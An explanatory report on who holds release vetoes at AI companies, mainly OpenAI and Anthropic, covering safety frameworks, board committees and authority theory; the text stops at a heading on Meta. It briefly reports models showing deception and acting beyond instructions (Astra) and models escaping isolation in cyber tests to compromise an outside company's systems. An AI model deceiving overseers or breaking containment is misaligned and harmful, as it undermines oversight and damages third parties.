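# Which corporate function holds the veto over AI releases

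## What a release veto is and who could hold one

A release veto is the power to unilaterally stop or delay the release of an AI model, even when others want to ship it. AI companies such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) test each new model before customers can use it, and sometimes they postpone the launch, restrict it to a few customers or cancel it. The company usually gives a reason but seldom names the person who decided.

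A recent case is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on September 28, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

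That's a reason to stop a model, but an outsider can't tell from it whether Jain stopped it, Jain advised and the chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, the board insisted, or a lawyer worried about lawsuits and the safety results were easier to announce. There's no evidence for the last possibility, but the public statement could have been the same. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called it a "seemingly unilateral decision" by OpenAI, which places the decision inside the company but doesn't identify who made it.

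### Kinds of release, and which ones a company can undo

"Release" covers several steps, and someone who can block one of them can't necessarily block the others.

The earliest release is internal, when the company's own staff use the model for coding, research or testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates three stages: research, where staff keep the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), then internal deployment, then external deployment. Companies differ in how much checking they do before internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, asked whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. The answers included "before", "after" and "partial", which meant that only the tests for certain dangers came first.

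A limited release makes the model available only to selected users or organisations. A government can also request one. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. A general release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer, but the model still runs on computers that the company controls. Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, goes further, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards.

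A company can cut off a selected customer's access in minutes. It can also take a generally released model off its servers, although users keep whatever they made with it. Once the company publishes a model's weights, however, nobody can recall them.

A company can end internal use of a model by turning it off, but that doesn't undo what the model has already done. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company. So if staff get a say only before the public launch, the company may have already taken some of the risk by then.

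### Who works on a launch

Lawyers check whether a new model complies with privacy, copyright and consumer law and, increasingly, with laws written for AI. They also review the marketing claims and draft the terms of use. Their employer judges them mainly on whether they prevent lawsuits and fines. The general counsel, the company's top lawyer, usually reports to the chief executive.

Public documents contain little about what lawyers can block. The best evidence about OpenAI is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The legal department oversees changes to the framework, and the company carries out continuing legal and compliance reviews of how staff manage risk. Lawyers therefore have a documented role in the rules, but no clause gives them the power to stop a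 launch.

Communications staff write the announcement, brief journalists and prepare answers to hostile questions. Policy staff talk to legislators and regulators. Employers tend to judge both groups on the company's reputation and its relations with government, and the heads of both usually report to the chief executive, directly or through one senior executive. Usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with a model, can be the responsibility of a different group. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) assigned them to its platform safety teams.

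Communications staff also rarely appear in the written rules. OpenAI's governance framework lists the people who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group (a staff group that recommends safeguards and release decisions), the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chiefs of information security and compliance, the general counsel, and "executive leadership". A communications or product chief could qualify only under that last phrase. They may still have influence without a formal role, for example by warning the chief executive directly that a feature will look terrible.

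Product staff decide what the model is for, where it appears, what it costs and when it launches. Companies judge them on user numbers, revenue and meeting deadlines, so they are usually the ones who want to ship, but they can also hold back a model that is slow, expensive or unpleasant to use. They report to the chief executive through a head of product or applications.

Safety staff test for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, build safeguards, and watch what happens after launch. Their success is hard to measure because it consists largely of incidents that never occur, while everyone can see a delay they cause. Who they report to varies a lot. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title would be VP of Research and Safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.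 Glaese reports to Chen, according to a commentary on the change, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. That puts Jain two steps below Chen.

Security staff protect model weights and customers' data from theft and help contain models during tests. Their employer judges them on breaches. In spring 2026, OpenAI's security staff reported to its president, Greg Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a thin source that relays reporting by The Information. Brockman reports to Altman, according to Palazzolo's July organisation chart in *OpenAI*.

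People inside and outside OpenAI disagree about whether its arrangement weakens safety staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk, meaning large-scale harm such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and told The Next Web that the leaders of this work all report to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). CTech quoted Brockman as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration" between research, safety, security and model development. The restructuring could both integrate safety work and weaken safety staff. Staff who sit with the researchers probably notice problems earlier, but any model they delayed would be one their boss's boss is responsible for.

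### From finished training to launch

Companies differ and the steps overlap, so what follows is a rough composite.

A veto can be used before training has finished. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards for its actions). The month before, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied a slower pace of development to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Because there is no launch date to miss at this stage, a hold may never become public.

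Once training ends, research leaders choose which version of the model to take forward. They can reject a candidate by not choosing it, and no one would call that a veto. The company then decides whether to let employees use the model, and whoever says no is refusing colleagues who want the new tool for their own work.

Safety staff test what a model can do and how it behaves before, during and after internal use, and outsiders may join them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, assess models and safeguards from inside the company. Assessors can report problems, but stopping a launch requires a separate power.

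Then someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework does not itself specify who. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards; if the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, and may be released to customers. For details, the framework refers to an older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight.

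Around the time lawyers finish their review, communications staff settle the wording and date, and product and engineering staff reserve the computing capacity. Any of them can delay the launch, if only by not being ready. A limited release adds another chance to refuse each time a customer is added. After general release, the same people can still press for a withdrawal, which means removing or rolling back the model or one of its features. A refusal at that stage is public and costs the company more.

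### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), supplied the standard terms for this problem. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A chief executive may hold formal authority while a department holds real authority.

Aghion and Tirole's explanation rests on information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, at least one of them so bad that neither would choose blindly. The superior learns which project is which with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. A superior who knows the facts picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate knows them, she does best to accept his proposal, or "rubber-stamp" it, as they call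 it, because his favourite project benefits her on average and overruling him in ignorance could be disastrous.

As an invented example, suppose a chief executive has the formal right to decide on every launch but understands the facts for 20% of them, while the team below understands the facts for 90%. The chief executive then decides 20% of launches on their own judgment and follows the team's proposal in another 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

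The superior's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α (between 0 and 1) is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. She keeps studying until one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in, which happens when g′(E) = (1 − αe)·B. The right-hand side shrinks as the subordinate gets better informed (higher e) or closer to her in aims (higher α). So a good, like-minded team gives its boss less reason to check its work. It also runs the other way: the more she checks, the less often his proposal carries the day and the less effort he puts into finding one.

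Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and two of them fit AI companies well: urgency, and overload, where a superior has too many matters to study any of them properly. In the July memo, as quoted in the commentary on the reorganisation, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". If so, whoever prepares the recommendation has probably gained real authority, whatever the formal rules are.

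The subordinate can also influence how much the superior learns. In the model, he volunteers information that would make her investigation easier only if he expects to gain more from her being informed than from keeping control. When their aims are far apart, he keeps quiet. A product team that badly wants to ship, and reports to an executive who might not, has the same reason to write a launch memo that is hard to read.

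A right to stop something afterwards is weaker than a right to approve it beforehand. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who lets a subordinate start a project and can reverse it later at a cost. She steps in only when the stakes exceed that cost and lets smaller mistakes stand. By the same reasoning, a board that reviews AI launches afterwards will tolerate problems it would have refused in advance, and it effectively cannot reverse a release once the company has published the model's weights.

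The basic model fits a launch imperfectly because it has one subordinate advising one superior, whereas at a launch the safety team and the product team may give the same chief executive opposite advice. Aghion and Tirole briefly discuss, without a full model, authority split among several superiors with different aims. If each superior has a veto, conflict between them can make a veto more likely. If they decide as a group, a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

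### Four tests of a veto

A job title won't settle whether someone has a release veto. Four questions get closer.

1. Must the function be asked? If the launch team chooses whether to consult the lawyers, the lawyers' power lasts as long as the launch team's goodwill.
2. Can it stop the release alone? A department that can only recommend has a voice. If it needs a second signature, the two signatories hold the veto jointly.
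3. Who can override it, and is the override recorded? An override is a superior's decision to release despite an objection. Inside a company somebody can override almost anyone, so the existence of an override doesn't make a veto worthless. A superior who must sign a dated record, which a board or a court may later read, will think harder than one who can do it in a hallway.
4. If it says nothing, does the model ship or wait? A team that is behind on its work delays the launch under one default and waives its objection under the other. In Aghion and Tirole's model nothing happens when nobody is informed. A launch with a public date may work the opposite way.

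Consider an invented company, Fernhill, that plans to launch a voice assistant on a Thursday. Its rules look like this:

| | Must be asked? | Can stop it alone? | Override recorded? | Silence means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety team | Yes | No, it advises the chief executive | Yes, in signed minutes | Wait |
| Lawyer | No, the launch manager decides | Yes | Yes, by the board | Wait, once asked |
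| Product head | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the chief executive | Ship after 48 hours |

The safety team finds that the assistant can imitate real people's voices and recommends a delay. The chief executive reads the report, disagrees and signs the minutes. The launch manager ticks "no legal issues" on a form, so the lawyer, who would have stopped the launch over the same feature, learns of the product from the news. The product head thinks the voices sound bad and intends to refuse the release, but is on a long trip and doesn't answer the request in time. The assistant ships on Thursday, although the safety team, the lawyer and the product head each had some claim to a veto and would have held the release back.

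Suppose that in Fernhill's ten earlier launches the chief executive had been too busy to study the test results and had followed the safety team's advice every time, including twice when it advised a delay. The team had real authority over those launches, and an outsider judging by the record would have thought it held a veto. It lost that authority the first time the chief executive read the results and disagreed with the team.

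## Reading the written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a launch. Anthropic's rules require the chief executive to decide jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. In one special case, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must also approve.

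A safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether it may release a model. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. Both deal only with catastrophic risk, so neither gives anyone the right to stop a model because it is embarrassing or likely to get the company sued.

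### The dangers OpenAI's framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause them: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help.

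The launch team must ask for approval if a release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and no earlier report on safeguards deals with the risks. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally goes through this process. A change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers retrain it, can also go through it, but minor updates normally don't.

OpenAI's framework also doesn't oblige the company to delay a release over smaller dangers, even when they may be excellent reasons to wait. For example, a safety employee might think that a new chatbot flatters unhappy people into bad decisions. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, such as the use of models to manipulate political views, which OpenAI now handles through its rules on model behaviour and customer use.

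When it's unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision. The group can therefore require a launch to go through the process, but it can't control the outcome.

### From test results to a decision

Before a launch, staff run automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous abilities and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. SAG reads the report and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

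If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It must try to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which favours fixes that let the launch go ahead.

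Every recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as the chief executive or their designee. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without SAG's participation, and the appendix states that SAG can't "filibuster", so SAG can't stop a release on its own, even by staying silent.

Other parts of the framework read more strictly. Under one rule, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Applying this rule still requires judgment, since SAG assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and leadership makes the final decision. A chief executive who overrules SAG can therefore conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company will have formally followed its rule.

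Sam Altman's right to designate someone else makes the decision harder to trace. He could hand the go/no-go decision to the head of research or to whoever runs the products, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce it. There's no evidence that he has given it to a product executive, but an outsider who reads "leadership approved the release" can't assume that Altman made the decision himself.

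Leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may then reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a divided group can still produce a recommendation. The framework describes the members as leaders from across the company but doesn't list them or reserve seats for particular departments.

OpenAI's rules for recording overrides are uneven. The company promises to document the reports SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. For major deployments, the company promises to publish its reasons for deploying, possibly redacted. Leadership doesn't have to explain in writing why it rejected a recommendation or tell the public that it did, although an employee could infer this by comparing the summary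 with what shipped. A model that never ships may leave no public record, because the promise to publish covers only deployments.

### Who writes the reports

Whoever prepares the evidence has real authority over a decision-maker too busy to check it, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. The framework doesn't assign the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report to any team. The obvious candidate is the Preparedness team, but it has no role in the framework's appendix on decisions.

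For that reason, it is hard to settle from the written rules whether OpenAI closed the team, which the Financial Times and the company dispute. Constantin (2026) objects in *OpenAI preparedness team* that, with separate senior staff responsible for biological risk and for hacking, "no single team now holds the whole picture".

OpenAI replies that the leaders of this work all report to Jain, which answers part of the objection. They cover the three areas that the framework tracks (hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement), and Jain and SAG can both consider them together. But a specialist on biological risk isn't responsible for noticing that a model's hacking ability makes a biological safeguard easier to remove, and Jain also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. Even if the Financial Times is right, closing the team broke no clause of the appendix and left SAG's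 formal position unchanged, though it may have changed the quality of the material SAG reads.

### When silence means stop

The framework has a much stronger default for Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra*, from September 1, 2026, designated Astra as the first model to meet that threshold for hacking, and did so under the existing framework. Two weeks earlier, in its post on the pace of development, OpenAI still said it "will evolve" the framework. On September 28 it was working on another framework, to codify its practices for documenting the safety of training runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out safeguards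 for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The expected update therefore seems to have come after Astra's designation, if it has come at all, and the April 2025 appendix still seems to be the best public guide to who decides.

OpenAI slowed its work in August, but some training continued. Whether that satisfied the rule depends on whether the security requirements it was writing at the time count as a Critical standard. Specifying such a standard requires updating the framework, and updates follow the ordinary procedure, in which SAG recommends and leadership decides. The chief executive is bound by the halt but can therefore lift it, unless the board intervenes.

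The same OpenAI post on the pace of development contains a more convincing example of a rule that stops work unless someone clears it. Automated monitors now watch the training and testing of OpenAI's stronger models whenever those models use tools. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't need the chief executive's signature to pause it.

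That power covers training runs and tests. A team that can pause an experiment can still only advise on releasing the finished model. The rule does suggest, though, that OpenAI can write one with a safe default when it wants to.

### The committee that can halt a release

The strongest written veto at either company belongs to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board. The *Preparedness Framework* gave it less power. Under the April 2025 text, the committee has "visibility" into the process and can review decisions and require reports, but the board holds the power to reverse decisions.

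The committee gained more power when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After pressure from Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as shareholders. Both attorneys general reached agreements with OpenAI in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what Jennings obtained in return for not objecting.

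Under those terms, the committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can order extra precautions and can stop a release altogether, even if the model would pass OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

That last condition separates the committee from SAG. If SAG finds that a model hasn't reached High, the framework gives SAG no basis for demanding further safeguards, but the committee could still stop the model. The terms also don't limit the committee to weapons, hacking and runaway AI research, so it could presumably act on a safety problem that the framework doesn't cover, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. It would struggle to justify a halt over copyright or an ugly product, because its subject is safety and security.

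None of the published terms requires OpenAI to submit each model to the committee before launch. If the committee doesn't act, the release goes ahead, so the veto is useful only if the committee learns of a problem early enough to use it.

No published term lets the chief executive override the committee. The nonprofit's board could presumably change the committee's membership, but that would take longer than an override, and OpenAI has to give Jennings advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. A commitment to a state attorney general is also harder to drop than a voluntary policy that the company can rewrite.

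### Could the committee use its power?

Critics doubt that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release in practice. Its members serve part-time, including its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. The committee has no visible staff of its own, and the nonprofit's board overlaps almost completely with the company's.

The lack of staff is probably the most serious of these problems. A chief executive can ask hundreds of employees to explain a test result, while a committee member with another job has to rely largely on what those same employees prepare. Under the terms published by the Delaware Department of Justice, the chair may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly get, plus any additional safety and security information they receive. But he doesn't get analysts, a budget or a guaranteed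 period to study a model before launch. The committee can require a report, but management would still write it.

Kolter has since testified about delays, which is evidence about how the committee uses its power. The written terms can't settle that.

The overlap between the boards is partly deliberate. The terms bar the committee's chair from the company's board, and they gave OpenAI one year, until late October 2026, to have at least two nonprofit directors (including the chair) who don't sit on that board. The other nonprofit directors may all sit on both. A director who has just approved a budget that depends on a launch may then have to decide, as a member of the safety committee, whether to stop that launch.

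But under the same agreement, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of shareholders. A person who sits on both boards therefore shouldn't have to choose between two conflicting duties when deciding about a dangerous model. On paper, avoiding lost revenue isn't a permissible reason to release it.

The reply is good as far as the law goes, but it leaves two gaps. First, somebody must classify the question as one of safety. If executives present a delay as a matter of product timing, directors may weigh the revenue in the normal way. Second, the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity doesn't always favour caution. The duty excludes profit as a reason to release, but directors who want to release can usually find another reason. They could sincerely believe that humanity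 benefits from an early release, or from OpenAI staying ahead of a more careless rival.

### What OpenAI's lawyers control

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much influence a department can have without a veto. It defines severe harm as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than in the older *Preparedness Framework*. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the older framework doesn't track as separate categories. The document exists to meet legal requirements, so lawyers have an obvious claim to run it.

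The legal department is in charge of updates to the document and decides which ones are required. The factors that legal staff consider also shape a yearly assessment of whether the document is still adequate. This gives the department power over future launches. If the lawyers conclude that a new law requires an extra test, the safety team has to run it and the product team has to wait, even if no lawyer has objected to any particular model.

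The appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* still applies to individual launches. When OpenAI announced the governance document in May 2026, it called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. If a compliance review finds that the company isn't following its process, the governance document provides for a remediation plan in some cases under the EU's code of practice, but it doesn't let the reviewer stop the launch.

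The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, outside the San Francisco hierarchy, may also have a claim to a veto. The company is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union, and its board oversees their risks for EU purposes. The governance document doesn't explicitly give the board the right to keep a model out of Europe. But the company is responsible for complying with the EU's code, so its directors have a reason to ask for a delay, which could be one explanation if a model ever launches everywhere except Europe.

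Material updates prepared by lawyers go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. It is unclear from the document whether either body can reject an update.

These texts cover withdrawals in less detail than launches. Under OpenAI's incident plan, response teams investigate problems after release and act to contain them, which could include taking a model offline. The public description doesn't identify who gives that order, so an outsider can't tell from it whether an engineer on duty could withdraw a model or would first need an executive's approval.

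### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, published every three to six months, about the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify them. Staff with the relevant expertise write the report. Other employees then criticise it, and trusted outsiders usually do too. The draft, the internal comments and any available outside comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO. Under the policy, those two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans for deployment or development.

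The policy has no rule for breaking a tie between the chief executive and the RSO. The most natural reading is that both must approve, so either can hold back a model that the other wants to release. That would make the RSO the only employee below the chief executive at either company whose objection can stop a release under a safety framework. A separate clause supports this reading by listing approval of relevant development and deployment decisions among the RSO's duties. Another has the RSO review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, which a lawyer might do at other companies.

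Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the formal procedure (drafting, comments, two approvals, notice to the board) applies to the Risk Report. For a launch between reports, the clearest protection is the RSO's duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions, and Anthropic doesn't define "relevant".

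The rules for internal use are looser still. When Anthropic determines that a model it already uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must then review how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The review is useful for learning from mistakes, but by then employees have had the model for weeks or months.

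Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust that elects part of the board, normally hear about the decision after Amodei and the RSO have made it. The policy requires the two to share the decision promptly, along with the Risk Report and the internal comments. The board can still act on what it learns, since the chief executive works for it. But the policy doesn't give it a period to object before a release, and if neither the board nor the trust objects, the plan goes ahead.

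The internal comments are the most useful part of this arrangement for tracing an override. If an expert wrote that the assessment was wrong and Amodei and the RSO approved it anyway, the board and the trust receive the objection along with the approval. At least 200 employees also see the full report, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all of those staff were entitled to the full version. Anthropic said it made the change because it needs to restrict very sensitive information as the company grows.

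### When the board and the trust must agree

The exception concerns arguments from what Anthropic calls marginal risk, in which a company admits that its model is dangerous but contends that rivals' models create much of that danger anyway. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Either can therefore stop the plan by not approving the report.

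Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic has a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In one version of the Risk Report, staff argue that the safeguards are strong enough to keep the danger low. Amodei and the RSO can approve that report and tell the board afterwards. In another version, staff concede that determined users will get past the safeguards, but argue that two competitors already sell equally dangerous models with weaker protection. The board and the trust have to agree to that version. The model is the same in both, so the argument for releasing it determines who gets a veto.

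Somebody has to decide whether rivals' models play a "major role" in the argument. The policy makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls about how to interpret and apply it, and doesn't assign this one to the board or the trust, so in practice the RSO probably decides when they must be consulted. As a check, a report that relies even partly on marginal risk has to explain how the comparison with competitors affected the conclusion. A director who reads that explanation afterwards could object that the argument needed the board's approval, but the model may already be available by then.

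OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* handles the same situation by setting conditions instead of requiring extra signatures. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if its own safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's. Leadership again decides whether those conditions hold, with SAG advising. Compared with Anthropic's rule, OpenAI's puts more limits on what leadership may approve but does less to involve people who don't run the company.

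The LTBT also has some smaller powers. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, it can require an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes. Reviewers need relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But a bad review doesn't stop a release, and it may come too late to affect one, because reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and the trust. Anthropic intends to work towards having the external review finished before the board and the trust conduct theirs, and may require this later.

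### How independent is the RSO?

The policy requires Anthropic to have an RSO, described as "a designated member of staff", but doesn't name the person. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Critics object to having an executive in the role. A chief science officer helps produce the models, and it's hard to judge your own work, particularly when a negative judgement delays it.

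A founder is a defensible choice for RSO. A junior RSO could have the same written authority and find it much harder to tell Amodei no. A founder understands the research, doesn't need the salary, and would attract attention by resigning. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an RSO who knows the facts first-hand has real authority that an outsider would have only with the research staff's help.

But this defends a particular kind of person, and the written rules don't guarantee that Anthropic will appoint one. They set no fixed term for the RSO, include no protection against dismissal, and don't specify who makes the appointment. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, the second signature is a weaker check than it appears. The rules do protect employees who want to report the RSO. Staff can take a possible breach of the policy to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO, and if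 the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports.

### Fewer automatic stops

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, changed the grounds for a veto. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, so the Responsible Scaling Officer could point to a missing safeguard and insist on delaying a model. Now Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to build from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

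Anthropic argues that a careful developer who pauses while others continue may leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers then set the pace. That may well be true, but it also means that fewer situations require a delay. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it leads in developing AI that can automate AI research, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises the same if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Otherwise, Amodei and the RSO may pause but don't have to. Version 3.1 made that freedom explicit after readers asked for clearer wording.

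Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold was already becoming a matter of judgement under the old version. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. When a test is inconclusive, the people who interpret it affect the outcome more than any list of required safeguards does.

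Anthropic has also been open about small departures from its rules. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and had replaced some specified tests under an ambiguous clause. It judged the risk to be minimal, lengthened the interval to six months and clarified the wording. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but it also shows the company resolving an awkward rule by changing it.

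OpenAI's chief executive has more power than Anthropic's to change the company's safety rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, including any that would weaken a safeguard, and the board must approve them after consulting the LTBT. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee can approve a change to the *Preparedness Framework* on SAG's recommendation without the board's prior consent, although the board may reverse the decision.

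### Do lawyers or communications staff have a veto?

None of these documents gives one to either group.

OpenAI's written rules give its lawyers no powers beyond updates and compliance reviews. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, legal concerns most visibly affect what people get to read. The company may redact a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect confidential information, but the copy for external reviewers may omit only what the law forbids Anthropic to share or what would endanger its legal rights. Anthropic deals with some statutory requirements in separate compliance documents. Neither company's safety framework assigns communications staff a part in the release procedure.

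Lawyers and communications staff could still get formal authority, because the rules define some roles in general terms. OpenAI's chief executive could put the general counsel or the head of communications on SAG, since its members come from across the company, and could even designate one of them to make the final decision. Anthropic could in principle appoint a lawyer as RSO. In each case the person's power would come from the appointment, and they would use it to judge catastrophic risk. A lawyer who wants to stop a launch because of a likely lawsuit has to persuade someone else.

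### Who decides under the written rules

The table covers only powers in the published documents. A board can usually also dismiss a chief executive.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | Who learns of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: release under the *Preparedness Framework* | SAG | Chief executive or designee | SSC can halt it; the board can reverse the decision | SSC has oversight; employees can request a summary; the public gets reasons for major deployments |
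| OpenAI: looser safeguards because of a rival's release | SAG | Chief executive or designee | SSC or the board | The public |
| OpenAI: change to the *Preparedness Framework* | SAG | Chief executive or designee | The board | Not specified |
| OpenAI: change to the *Frontier Governance Framework* | SAG, executives, or the heads of safety, preparedness, security, compliance or legal | Legal oversees the process; final approver not specified | Not specified | For material changes, the SSC, OpenAI Ireland's board and the public |
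| Anthropic: Risk Report and resulting release plans | Staff experts | Chief executive and RSO | Nobody under the policy | Board, LTBT and staff; the public gets a redacted report |
| Anthropic: Risk Report that relies largely on marginal risk | Staff experts, then the chief executive and RSO | Board and LTBT, both of which must approve | Nobody under the policy | Staff; the public gets a redacted report |
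| Anthropic: change to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chief executive and RSO | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Nobody under the policy | The public, by the date it takes effect |

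## Reading the rules at other companies and the powers of governments

Of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, only Meta publishes the job titles of the people who approve a release. Microsoft and Amazon refer to senior executives without identifying them, Google DeepMind refers to a "governance function", and xAI doesn't mention anyone. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but they don't have to name who can stop a release. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, while the US federal government has mostly relied on requests.

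### Two approvers at Meta

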